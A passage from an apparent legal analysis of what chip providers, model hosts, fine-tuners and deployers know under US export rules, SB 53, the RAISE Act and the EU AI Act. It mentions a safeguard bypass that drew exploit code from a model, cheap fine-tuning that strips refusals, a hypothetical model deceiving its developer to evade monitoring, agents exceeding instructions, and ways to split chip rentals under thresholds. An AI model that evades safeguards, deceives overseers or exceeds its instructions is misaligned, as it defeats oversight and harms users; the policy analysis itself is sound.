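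**Later changes of use.** If an overseas data center starts to provide significant computing power to covered customers after the chips arrive, BIS requires a license from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". If F rented 700 chips in March and asked for 100 more in June, the operator would need a license before switching on the additional chips. It should also need one if a Chinese company bought F's parent when F was already renting 800. Building the chips into a foreign server doesn't avoid the requirement, because the EAR's usual exemption for some foreign-made products with only a small share of US content doesn't apply here.

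**The 90-day deadline.** Data centers that already served covered customers above the threshold before publication must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027, if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to regulatory text quoted by Morrison Foerster, which suggests that the main threat is losing access to new chips. In BIS's summary, the deadline isn't limited to operators that know they have covered customers, so an operator with hundreds of existing contracts would be unwise to wait for a warning sign before finding out who owns its largest customers.

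**Recommender systems.** The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. F prices loans, so it can't use this exemption. A Chinese video app could, even if it rented 5,000 chips. If the app started using the chips to train language models, the provider would need a license from that point. But a provider rarely sees its customers' code, so it might learn of the change only from the customer.

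**Ownership.** BIS states that data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. This inquiry is wider than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese investor's 10 percent stake in F wouldn't by itself make F a covered customer, but the operator should still find out about the investor and ask whether it controls F in some other way.

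The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, whatever the exporter knows about their use. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. If F's data center belongs to a Malaysian company, BIS can therefore ask about tenants before any new chips arrive. If it belongs to an American company, new chips can arrive without a license, and BIS must rely mostly on the knowledge trigger.

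### What the operator knew about Firm F

The operator of F's data center knows from the size of the rental that it is over the threshold, but may not even know F's name. The rule covers "indirect" access, so a rental through a reseller still counts. Whether the operator had knowledge depends on what it noticed and what it did next.

Convincing forged records would protect the operator as well as the reseller. If the reseller instead refuses to name its customer, the operator faces a red flag listed in BIS's 2025 guidance, a cloud company's inability to confirm that its users aren't based in China. The refusal doesn't make a Chinese parent highly probable, because resellers often keep customers secret for an innocent reason, to stop operators from dealing with them directly. But an operator that signs without resolving the red flag has little evidence of due diligence.

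The operator's own records can decide whether it had knowledge. If nearly all the logins to the 1,000 chips come from one office building in Shenzhen, and a company in that building sends the support requests, a manager who reads these records and does nothing is consciously disregarding them. Logins alone are weaker evidence, since a Singaporean company can employ engineers in Shenzhen. If the operator stops keeping login records so that nobody will ask about them, BIS could treat that as willful avoidance.

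The operator can do all of this without reading F's data, but it needs to combine the reseller's customer file with its own usage logs. Neither company would normally see both records in full. The operator's contract with the reseller can require it to identify any end user of more than, say, 100 chips, name the user's ultimate parent and report any change.

The knowledge trigger may be more lenient toward the operator than the older headquarters requirement, which probably imposes strict liability. An operator that F deceived could therefore have no liability under § 744.24 but still face a civil penalty if the older rule also covered the chips.

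### Splitting the order

F could try to stay under the threshold by renting from several operators. The outcome depends mostly on how the sites are connected:

| How F rents | TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips from one data center | 15,824,000 | Yes |
| 500 chips in each of two linked data centers | 7,912,000 each; 15,824,000 together | Yes |
| 334, 333 and 333 chips from three unconnected operators | At most 5,285,216 each | No |
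| 700 chips from one data center, then 100 more | 11,076,800, then 12,659,200 | Yes, from the second order |

In the third row, F gets the same computing power as in the first, and none of the operators appears to need a license under § 744.24. Each sees a mid-sized customer, and none knows about the other two. A reseller that arranged all three rentals would know the total, but the threshold applies to the data centers, not the customer. F would still be at risk because the EAR separately forbid transactions made with intent to evade them. An operator that learned the purpose of the split would also be at risk.

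The threshold is harder to evade for a company training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. If F joined the three sites through its own software, BIS could argue that F had linked them. The operators might reply that they share nothing and that only their customer is working across all three. Separate jobs need no such connection, so F could tune its loan model at one site and run it for customers at the other two.

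To close this gap by counting chips per customer, someone would have to collect the figures from every provider and add them up, because a provider can't count what a customer rents elsewhere. Even then, F could rent through three shell companies with different names.

### Were earlier rentals lawful?

The invented case assumes that supplying F required a license. For rentals before November 19, 2026, lawyers disagree.

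In Wiley's view, until then US export controls "did not bar data centers from providing remote access" to places where shipping the same chips would have required a license. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* likewise describes almost twenty years in which providing cloud computing power didn't count as an export. The House seems to have seen a gap as well, since according to Latham & Watkins it passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, to give BIS authority over remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that supports such a law, says existing controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing. BIS itself called its November restrictions new.

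The opposing argument concerns the chips rather than the rental. The headquarters requirement covers advanced chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. It dates from November 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed it in May. If an operator signed a contract with F and then ordered 1,000 H100s to fulfill it, the chips were arguably for F, even though the operator kept ownership of them. The example BIS gave in the text of the older rule was a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad. Such a provider acquires chips and runs them itself, whereas F is a tenant, so the example does little to support the wider reading.

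The 2009 opinion gives each side some support. BIS considered computers exported on the condition that nationals of certain countries not use them, even remotely. It held that the condition still applied "even if the computer or software will be used to provide a service". But it lifted the condition for clouds in which work moves among so many machines that nobody can tell which one a user is on. BIS also warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. A customer that reserves 1,000 specific chips for a year is much easier to link to particular hardware than the customers BIS had in mind.

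The 2009 opinion is better read as settling whether a rental is an export, but not whether the earlier shipment of the chips needed a license. An operator that built a data center for general business and later rented part of it to F probably broke no rule, unless it knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. An operator that bought chips specifically for F has a much weaker case that it complied. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS included "significant but contestable" assertions about past deployments in the November rule, so BIS may pursue the issue.

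The answer still matters for chips already in place, because if the original shipment was illegal, General Prohibition Ten could apply to anyone who finances, services or buys those chips knowing about the violation. BIS's May guidance allowed bona fide data center operators to keep running their chips for the time being, but only if they were otherwise complying with the EAR, which is the point in dispute. A bank lending against a data center should therefore compare the date of each large tenant's contract with the date the operator ordered the chips.

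### Reporting and stopping dangerous training

Other proposals focus on what a customer does with the chips, regardless of who owns the customer. The 2024 proposal would have required US providers to report certain training runs by foreign customers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this duty would have applied whenever a provider had "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result" in training a large model usable for malicious hacking. The proposal defined knowledge much as the EAR do.

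Under a rule like this, a provider can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's code by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the rental. The 2023 executive order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. F's 1,000 H100s, running at full speed for a year, would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of that, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. A cluster of 758 H100s, just under the November threshold, would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶. A provider could therefore rule out most customers with this calculation and question only the few whose rentals are large enough.

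Size alone is a crude sign of danger, however. A small run that fine-tunes an existing model for hacking could do more harm than a large one that trains a weather model, and the provider can't tell which is more dangerous by counting chips. A customer can also hide the size of a run by splitting it among several providers. This is the best argument for having providers report to a central government office instead of judging alone, since the office could see that one customer was using chips at several providers.

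According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the abandoned rule added a red flag for companies providing computing services to help certain foreign customers train models with export-controlled weights. BIS dropped the control on model weights along with the rule, so providers now have the chip threshold but no export classification that identifies a dangerous model.

A provider can easily cut off a customer because it controls the machines, but a mistaken cutoff can ruin an honest company. Pausing does less harm, because developers usually save copies of a model during training, and a customer that satisfies the provider's questions can resume from the last copy. A sensible contract would let the provider freeze any expansion at the first unexplained red flag, pause the whole rental if the customer doesn't answer within a few days, and end it if the answers prove false. Without such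 a term, a provider that suspects F may hesitate to act because F could sue for breach of contract, and BIS would hold each further day of service after a clear warning against the provider.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority to impose such duties, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology, it would cover some foreign use of chips located in the United States. After the House vote, the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. IAPS argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and should cover more kinds of service. Under a narrow definition, a customer that can't rent bare chips may still be able to rent a finished training service that runs on the same machines.

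## Model developers, API providers and model hosts

A compute provider can count a customer's chips but rarely sees what they are computing. What companies that supply the model know depends on how they supply it. A developer has its own test results. A company that sells remote access, usually through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model), also sees prompts and payments. A host of downloadable models sees little after the download.

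A host that lets visitors run a model on the host's machines is a provider of remote access for those visitors, but not for people who download the model.

### Disclosure laws and the developer's test results

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer should have foreseen the harm. The developer's own tests are often the best evidence, but they normally stay inside the company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to record and share some of this evidence. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

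The California law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results with each new model. Roughly every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must also report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. If it blacks out part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, so a court could still order the company to produce it.

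SB 53 also requires a large developer to let staff who work on these risks report concerns anonymously. The developer must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. Under a test like OFAC's, which depends mainly on what managers knew, directors would find it hard to claim they did not know about a danger that appeared in a quarterly summary.

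The word "discovering" leaves room for delay. Suppose an engineer finds on Monday that a model in ordinary use deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. If a review committee takes three weeks to confirm this, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only then. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closes most of this gap by starting a 72-hour reporting deadline when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. The 72 hours would therefore probably start on Monday. The developer must actually have learned the facts, but whether they are sufficient depends on what a reasonable developer would conclude from them.

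A developer might respond to these laws by testing less, because tests, like the monitoring that Arlen and Kraakman studied, leave evidence. Several provisions reduce this incentive. It doesn't count as an incident when a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over a violation. Neither law punishes a developer for a false statement about risk that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

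The protection is incomplete because an exemption from public records requests doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy during a lawsuit. New York's law also leaves other legal remedies intact and allows the developer to argue that somebody else in the chain caused the harm.

A larger weakness is that each developer writes its own safety framework. SB 53 penalizes a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its framework but doesn't require any particular test, so a cautious lawyer can reduce the company's exposure by promising less. A vague promise is harder to defend in New York, which requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the California penalty is at most 0.2 percent of that, and a lawsuit after a disaster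 would cost far more. The laws are therefore unlikely to end the standard tests that large developers already publish. They are more likely to discourage optional tests that go beyond the framework and to make staff careful about how they word findings. California's first annual summary of incident reports, due from January 1, 2027, will give only anonymized totals and won't show which tests companies decided against.

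Neither law helps Firm F's borrowers. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so the developer of the model F downloaded doesn't have to report how badly the model prices loans.

### Remote access and the June 2026 controls

In June 2026 the US government imposed a rule that depended on information one provider of remote access did not have about its users. On June 9 the AI developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

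On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to require a license regardless of what the company knew. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second comes from the EAR and covers items at unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

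From then on, Anthropic needed a license to give either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those it employed. To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to know every user's nationality. Billing and internet addresses show only location, and a Canadian living in Ohio has American ones. A provider can see a corporate customer's account but may not know which employee is using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told business customers to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, including through internal tools and automated agents.

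Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Smith & Wesson had successfully argued that nobody had identified particular illegal sales, but that argument would not have helped Anthropic. Serving even one unlicensed foreign user would have violated the letter, and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users.

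The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also considered the threat overstated.

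The legal basis was doubtful. The order went against BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing, which Mayer Brown notes were still on the agency's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if the technology is released to them, and a user who receives an answer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government's best reply is that users can distill the model, which means training a new model on many of its answers to extract some of its abilities. The essay compares this to reverse engineering a finished program, and that possibility has never led BIS to treat sharing such a program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

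Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the authority more plausible when applied to particular answers. An answer that explains how to attack a computer system could itself be controlled technology. That would justify filtering dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign access makes sense only if the filters don't work. The ban's worldwide scope is also hard to derive from an EAR provision about military-intelligence users in listed countries. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order.

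The controls ended in two stages, without a ruling on these questions. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic then only had to know whether a customer was on the approved list, which is far easier to establish than each person's nationality. On June 30 the department withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on future releases, and disclose malicious activity involving the models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement but, as Spencer Fane points out, set no criteria for doing so.

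Those commitments matter more for the knowledge standard than the lifted controls do, because a provider that has promised to report malicious use has to look for it. Anthropic had already begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that large companies had previously been able to negotiate to have none of their data kept, and that the change scared some of them away. A provider with a month of records will have to explain why it didn't check them, while one that keeps nothing in order to protect privacy can honestly deny knowing what a customer asked last week.

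Automatic filters make it harder to decide what a provider knows. Suppose a provider's software flags 400 of one customer's requests as attempts to write malware, and no employee reads the alerts. Under an actual-knowledge rule, the provider could argue, as Sulyma did, that it did not know what it had not read. OFAC's version of "reason to know" would probably cover the alerts because the information was readily available. Under the EAR, the result could depend on why nobody read them. An instruction to leave large customers' alerts unopened would look like willful avoidance, whereas a backlog would look like carelessness.

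### Notices to hosts in Europe, the United States and Britain

Lawmakers wrote the main rules for hosts with videos, posts and shop listings in mind, and under most of them a host becomes responsible only after it learns about a particular item.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host from liability for content its users upload as long as it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal. Against a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it keeps its protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it, and the law sets no fixed deadline. The host has no general duty to monitor uploads, and it doesn't lose protection simply by checking them voluntarily in good faith, although what it finds counts as knowledge.

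A notice under the DSA should give the item's exact location and a substantiated explanation of why it is illegal. The notice gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". General awareness that the service contains illegal material isn't enough to establish knowledge.

The US copyright safe harbor, in section 512 of the Copyright Act, works similarly but protects only against copyright claims. A host loses it by failing to act promptly after gaining actual knowledge of infringement, or after becoming aware of facts that make infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York explained that red flag knowledge requires the host to be actually aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. In *Capitol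 Records v. Vimeo* (2016), the same court held that it wasn't enough for an employee to have seen a video containing a famous song, since an ordinary employee can't be expected to know whether the user had a license.

BIS's red flags call for an investigation, but a copyright red flag is a fact so plain that the host must remove the item. The host has no duty to investigate less obvious signs of infringement. A notice that omits essential details, such as which work and which file, generally can't be used to show knowledge. The safe harbor has become less valuable since *Cox*, which reduced hosts' liability.

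For most other harms, US law has no notice rule. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of its users' content, and courts have generally applied it even after the host received a complaint. A host that runs an uploaded model on its own machines has a weaker claim to this protection because it helps produce each answer.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a program or file "made or adapted" for creating sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. A general image model doesn't meet that definition merely because someone could misuse it, but a version fine-tuned on abuse images does. Following the approach of earlier British laws on such images, the bill protects a host that stores a user's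 file if the host had no actual knowledge of what the file was and promptly removed it or blocked access once it knew.

A host cannot lawfully confirm a complaint about this offense by generating an abuse image, because producing one is itself a crime. It therefore has to judge by the file's name, description and sample prompts, and by the uploader's other models. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorized testers check whether models can produce such images, which would give hosts a lawful source of confirmation.

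### How specific a notice about a model has to be

When a video is illegal, it is usually because of what it shows, which a host can check by watching it. A model is a file of numbers, and a host can't tell from reading them whether the model breaks a law. A useful notice about a model therefore has to identify three things.

A notice should first identify the exact version of the model by naming the page, the file and the revision. A model's page may contain dozens of revisions, and other users may have uploaded compressed or retrained copies. With those details, the host can compute the file's digital fingerprint and recognize identical copies elsewhere on its site, though even slight further training changes the fingerprint.

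The second is evidence that someone else can reproduce, such as the inputs, settings and outputs. The DSA excuses a host from detailed legal analysis but does not settle how much technical work it must do. It seems fair to expect a diligent company to run twenty prompts on a machine it already owns, but not to audit the model for a month. The evidence should also show what the model adds to existing tools. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for bypasses of safeguards that rates, among other things, how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools and how many harmful tasks it enables. These two criteria would also help a host sort complaints. For example, a report that a model can explain a well-known attack is weak evidence if a search engine can explain it too.

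The third is the connection between the model and a broken law, and most notices would fail on this point. The purpose of a model made to produce abuse images is enough to establish the connection. The connection is almost as clear for a folder of pirated books uploaded as training data. It is much harder to say whether the weights of a model trained on those books are an illegal copy. In November 2025 a London court held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, while a Munich court held that a language model that had memorized song lyrics did contain copies of them. A host that receives a complaint about weights can hardly avoid a detailed legal examination. The connection is weaker still for a general model that one person used in a fraud, because the file is lawful and the complaint is about its user.

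### The host of Firm F's model

Before anyone complains, the host knows that F's account uploaded a loan-pricing model, that the description promises accuracy for all groups of borrowers, and how many times the model has been downloaded. None of this suggests illegality. The host surely knows that some of the thousands of models on its site are inaccurate, but that isn't knowledge about F's version. If its staff had tested the model before featuring it on the front page, whatever they found would count as the host's knowledge.

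What a complaint changes depends on its contents. The table assumes that the DSA applies to the host.

| The host receives | What it then knows | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A borrower's email: "AI from your site overcharged me" | Nothing about a particular model | Ask which lender and which model |
| A consumer group's report naming F's exact revision, with 200 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's neighborhood and get different risk scores | That the model behaves this way, if the host repeats the test; probably not that the file is illegal | Send the report to F and ask for an answer within days; add a warning to the page; stop running the model on its own machines |
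| A regulator's decision that lenders may not lawfully use that revision | That supplying it for lending is illegal, with no legal analysis needed | Remove it promptly, tell F why, and look for identical copies |

The second row is the difficult one. A lender may have a lawful reason for using neighborhood data, and the host can't tell without knowing the lender's business and the local law. The host would probably keep its DSA protection if it left the file up. But it would now know about the defect, and in an ordinary negligence case a court could ask why it kept displaying F's claim of accuracy without comment. Adding a warning takes little effort and doesn't require the host to decide whether the law has been broken.

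Removing the file wouldn't stop the lender, which already has a copy. If users must log in to download, the host may have a list of accounts that downloaded the file, and it can send them the consumer group's report. The lender would then be warned and could act.

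## Fine-tuners and deployers

If the host forwards the consumer group's report, it reaches the two companies closest to the borrowers: F, which changed the model, and the lender, which decides every day whether to keep using it. In this example, the lender and its borrowers are in the European Union, whose AI Act has the most detailed rules on which of the original developer's responsibilities each company takes on. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name.

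### Changing what a system is for

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to assess people's creditworthiness or suitability for a job. These providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer has a provider's responsibilities for that version, but it generally still has to give the new provider information and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

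F fits the third situation because it took a general model and made it price loans, and it would fit even without the fine-tuning. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs to a general model with a carefully written prompt. The company trains nothing, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it chose a high-risk purpose. F could argue that it licensed only a model and that the lender built the system, but F's own description advertises loan pricing, which weakens that argument.

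The lender could also become a provider by accident. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and some HR staff use it to compare job candidates, although they still rank the candidates themselves. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider. The same question arises when a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot and asks for the main risks. If the answer were always yes, many ordinary businesses would need conformity assessments for software they bought for tasks such as writing emails.

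The rule fits AI agents worst, because an agent with access to a company's files may start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Schnurr points out that Article 25 assumes somebody chose the purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that agents widen the knowledge gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that making providers disclose more doesn't solve the problem of divided responsibility.

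### When a modification is substantial

A substantial change to a high-risk system already on the market can make it a new system. Under the AI Act, a change is substantial if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. Whoever makes such a change needs a new conformity assessment. General EU guidance on product rules suggests that tests on the unaffected parts don't need repeating.

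Suppose F had its system assessed for personal loans under €20,000. If the lender starts using the system to set credit limits for existing customers, the lender has probably changed its purpose and become the provider. Smaller changes are harder to classify. Schnurr discusses several for a retailer's hiring software: using it for every job instead of only entry-level ones, retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications, changing the scoring weights through a menu the vendor supplied, and receiving an update in which the vendor replaces the underlying model. The equivalent of all four could happen at the lender in an ordinary year. Even changing the weights, which involves no change to the code, could raise the price for one group of borrowers.

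Whether yearly retraining is a substantial modification often depends on what F wrote in its first assessment. It isn't one if F planned for the retraining and tested its limits. Assessing broadly at the start costs F more, but if F assesses narrowly, its customers may become providers without realizing it, so a lender should read the assessment before it signs.

Some dangerous changes leave no one responsible under this test. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor recalibrates a system that scores patients before surgery, a planned update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. A second vendor's system uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm, and the new scores may fall outside the range on which that vendor tested it. The alarm system may then get worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, and only the hospital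 can see both systems.

Schnurr asks the Commission to list which changes count and which don't, as medical device regulators already do. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that included the paper, and such lists would suit them. But the uncertain cases arise from the AI Act's own wording, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on them in June 2026.

F and the lender have some time before the high-risk rules apply. According to National Law Review, an amending regulation moved their start date for credit assessment, hiring and similar uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026.

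### One third of the original training compute

Providers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties, which apply whatever the models are used for. They must document the model, help the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The AI Act doesn't say when somebody who modifies such a model becomes a provider, so the Commission addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

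Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The ratio is easy to estimate because the European Commission (2025) treats training compute as roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If the fine-tuner trains the whole model, the number of parameters stays the same and cancels out. The ratio is then roughly the amount of new data, counted once for every pass through it, divided by the amount of original data. Developers measure both amounts in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

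Suppose the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, and F fine-tuned it on 100,000 loan files of 1,000 tokens each. F went through the files three times, so it processed 300 million tokens.

| Change to the model | Tokens processed | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples of 500 tokens, five passes | 25,000 | 0.00000017% |
| F's fine-tuning | 300 million | 0.002% |
| The Commission's line | 5 trillion | 33.3% |

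F would need almost 17,000 times as much data to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning is meant to fall below it.

The first row matters more for safety. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Somebody who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and publishes the result can therefore make it much more dangerous while staying more than a hundred million times below the threshold.

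A regulator could argue that the one-third threshold is only indicative and that the real test is whether the risk changes significantly. A modifier would have a good reply, because the Commission's FAQ describes the exceptional cases as "specifically" those above one third. The FAQ also notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the AI Act.

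The Commission reasons that this much computing power will probably change a model significantly. That may be right about capabilities, which usually take a lot of training to add, but removing a safeguard takes very little training. A modifier can apply a compute test before starting work, whereas a test of effects would require every student who adapts a model to evaluate it for danger. A reasonable compromise would keep the compute threshold and add a short list of changes that always count as significant, beginning with the deliberate removal of safeguards. The Commission says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

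Who counts as having modified a model can also depend on who controls the weights. The guidelines suggest that when a customer fine-tunes through an API, the company holding the weights may be the one modifying the model. That would fit Qi's experiment, in which OpenAI ran the training and could have refused the data. The suggestion doesn't help identify the modifier when the weights are open.

A modifier that can't be expected to know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, may face a much lower threshold. The guidelines then substitute one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. Suppose F's model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The substitute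 threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², which is 63 times lower. Fine-tuning this model on 100 billion tokens would cross the substitute threshold while using less than 1 percent of the original compute. A modifier therefore gains nothing by not knowing the figure, as it might under a rule that requires actual knowledge, and a large fine-tuner has a reason to ask the developer for it.

F's fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, well below both thresholds. F's 1,000 H100s could do that in about two minutes at full speed, so the reseller has good reason to ask what the one-year rental is for.

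A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, though, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that below the threshold it isn't always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply. Article 25 resolves this for F because loan pricing is high-risk, but not for a general chatbot without safeguards, which may have no high-risk purpose.

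### The American 25 percent limit

US export rules once used a similar ratio. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set conditions for "validated end users", data center companies that BIS had approved to receive advanced chips. These companies generally couldn't train the most advanced closed models outside a group of favored countries, or for customers based outside those countries, but they could fine-tune one if the fine-tuning used no more than 25 percent of the original training operations.

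A modification that used 30 percent of the original model's training compute would have exceeded the American limit but not the European one. The two limits have different purposes. BIS wanted to control where companies could build powerful models, and it thought a fine-tune over 25 percent looked like a way to disguise new training. The Commission wanted to decide who must document a model. A fine-tune that strips out safeguards uses too little compute to reach either limit.

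The American limit almost certainly ended in November 2026, when BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had added the limit to the Code of Federal Regulations in January 2025. The limit was still in the code in late August. It also applied only to models in an export category that BIS created in the same rule and has since dropped.

### What the lender has to watch

From December 2027 the lender will have duties of its own, even if F remains the provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, manage input data, and keep logs. The deployer must also tell people when AI is helping to decide about them, and report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities.

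The duty to report depends on a form of constructive knowledge. The deployer must report the risk and suspend use if it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The consumer group's 200 pairs of applications would probably give the lender that reason, because unequal treatment threatens a fundamental right. The lender wouldn't need to be sure, and it couldn't wait for F to agree.

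The monitoring duty applies before any complaint arrives. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, warns that many companies think an organizational chart proves human oversight. An inspector would want the reviewer's name, the conditions that trigger an intervention and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. The lender must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Someone with a five-year loan may not learn about the overcharge for two years, so six months looks too short for loans.

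A lender can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions mean a deployer ought to know about this kind of harm, even if nobody could predict the particular failure. They are promoting their own system for registering AI agents, so they have an interest in emphasizing the danger, but the legal point is an old one. Negligence generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens.

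Suppliers can share the blame with deployers. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling screening software had acted as the employers' agent. Under that reasoning, F might be directly liable for decisions the lender had handed over to the model.

### Europe's new product liability rules

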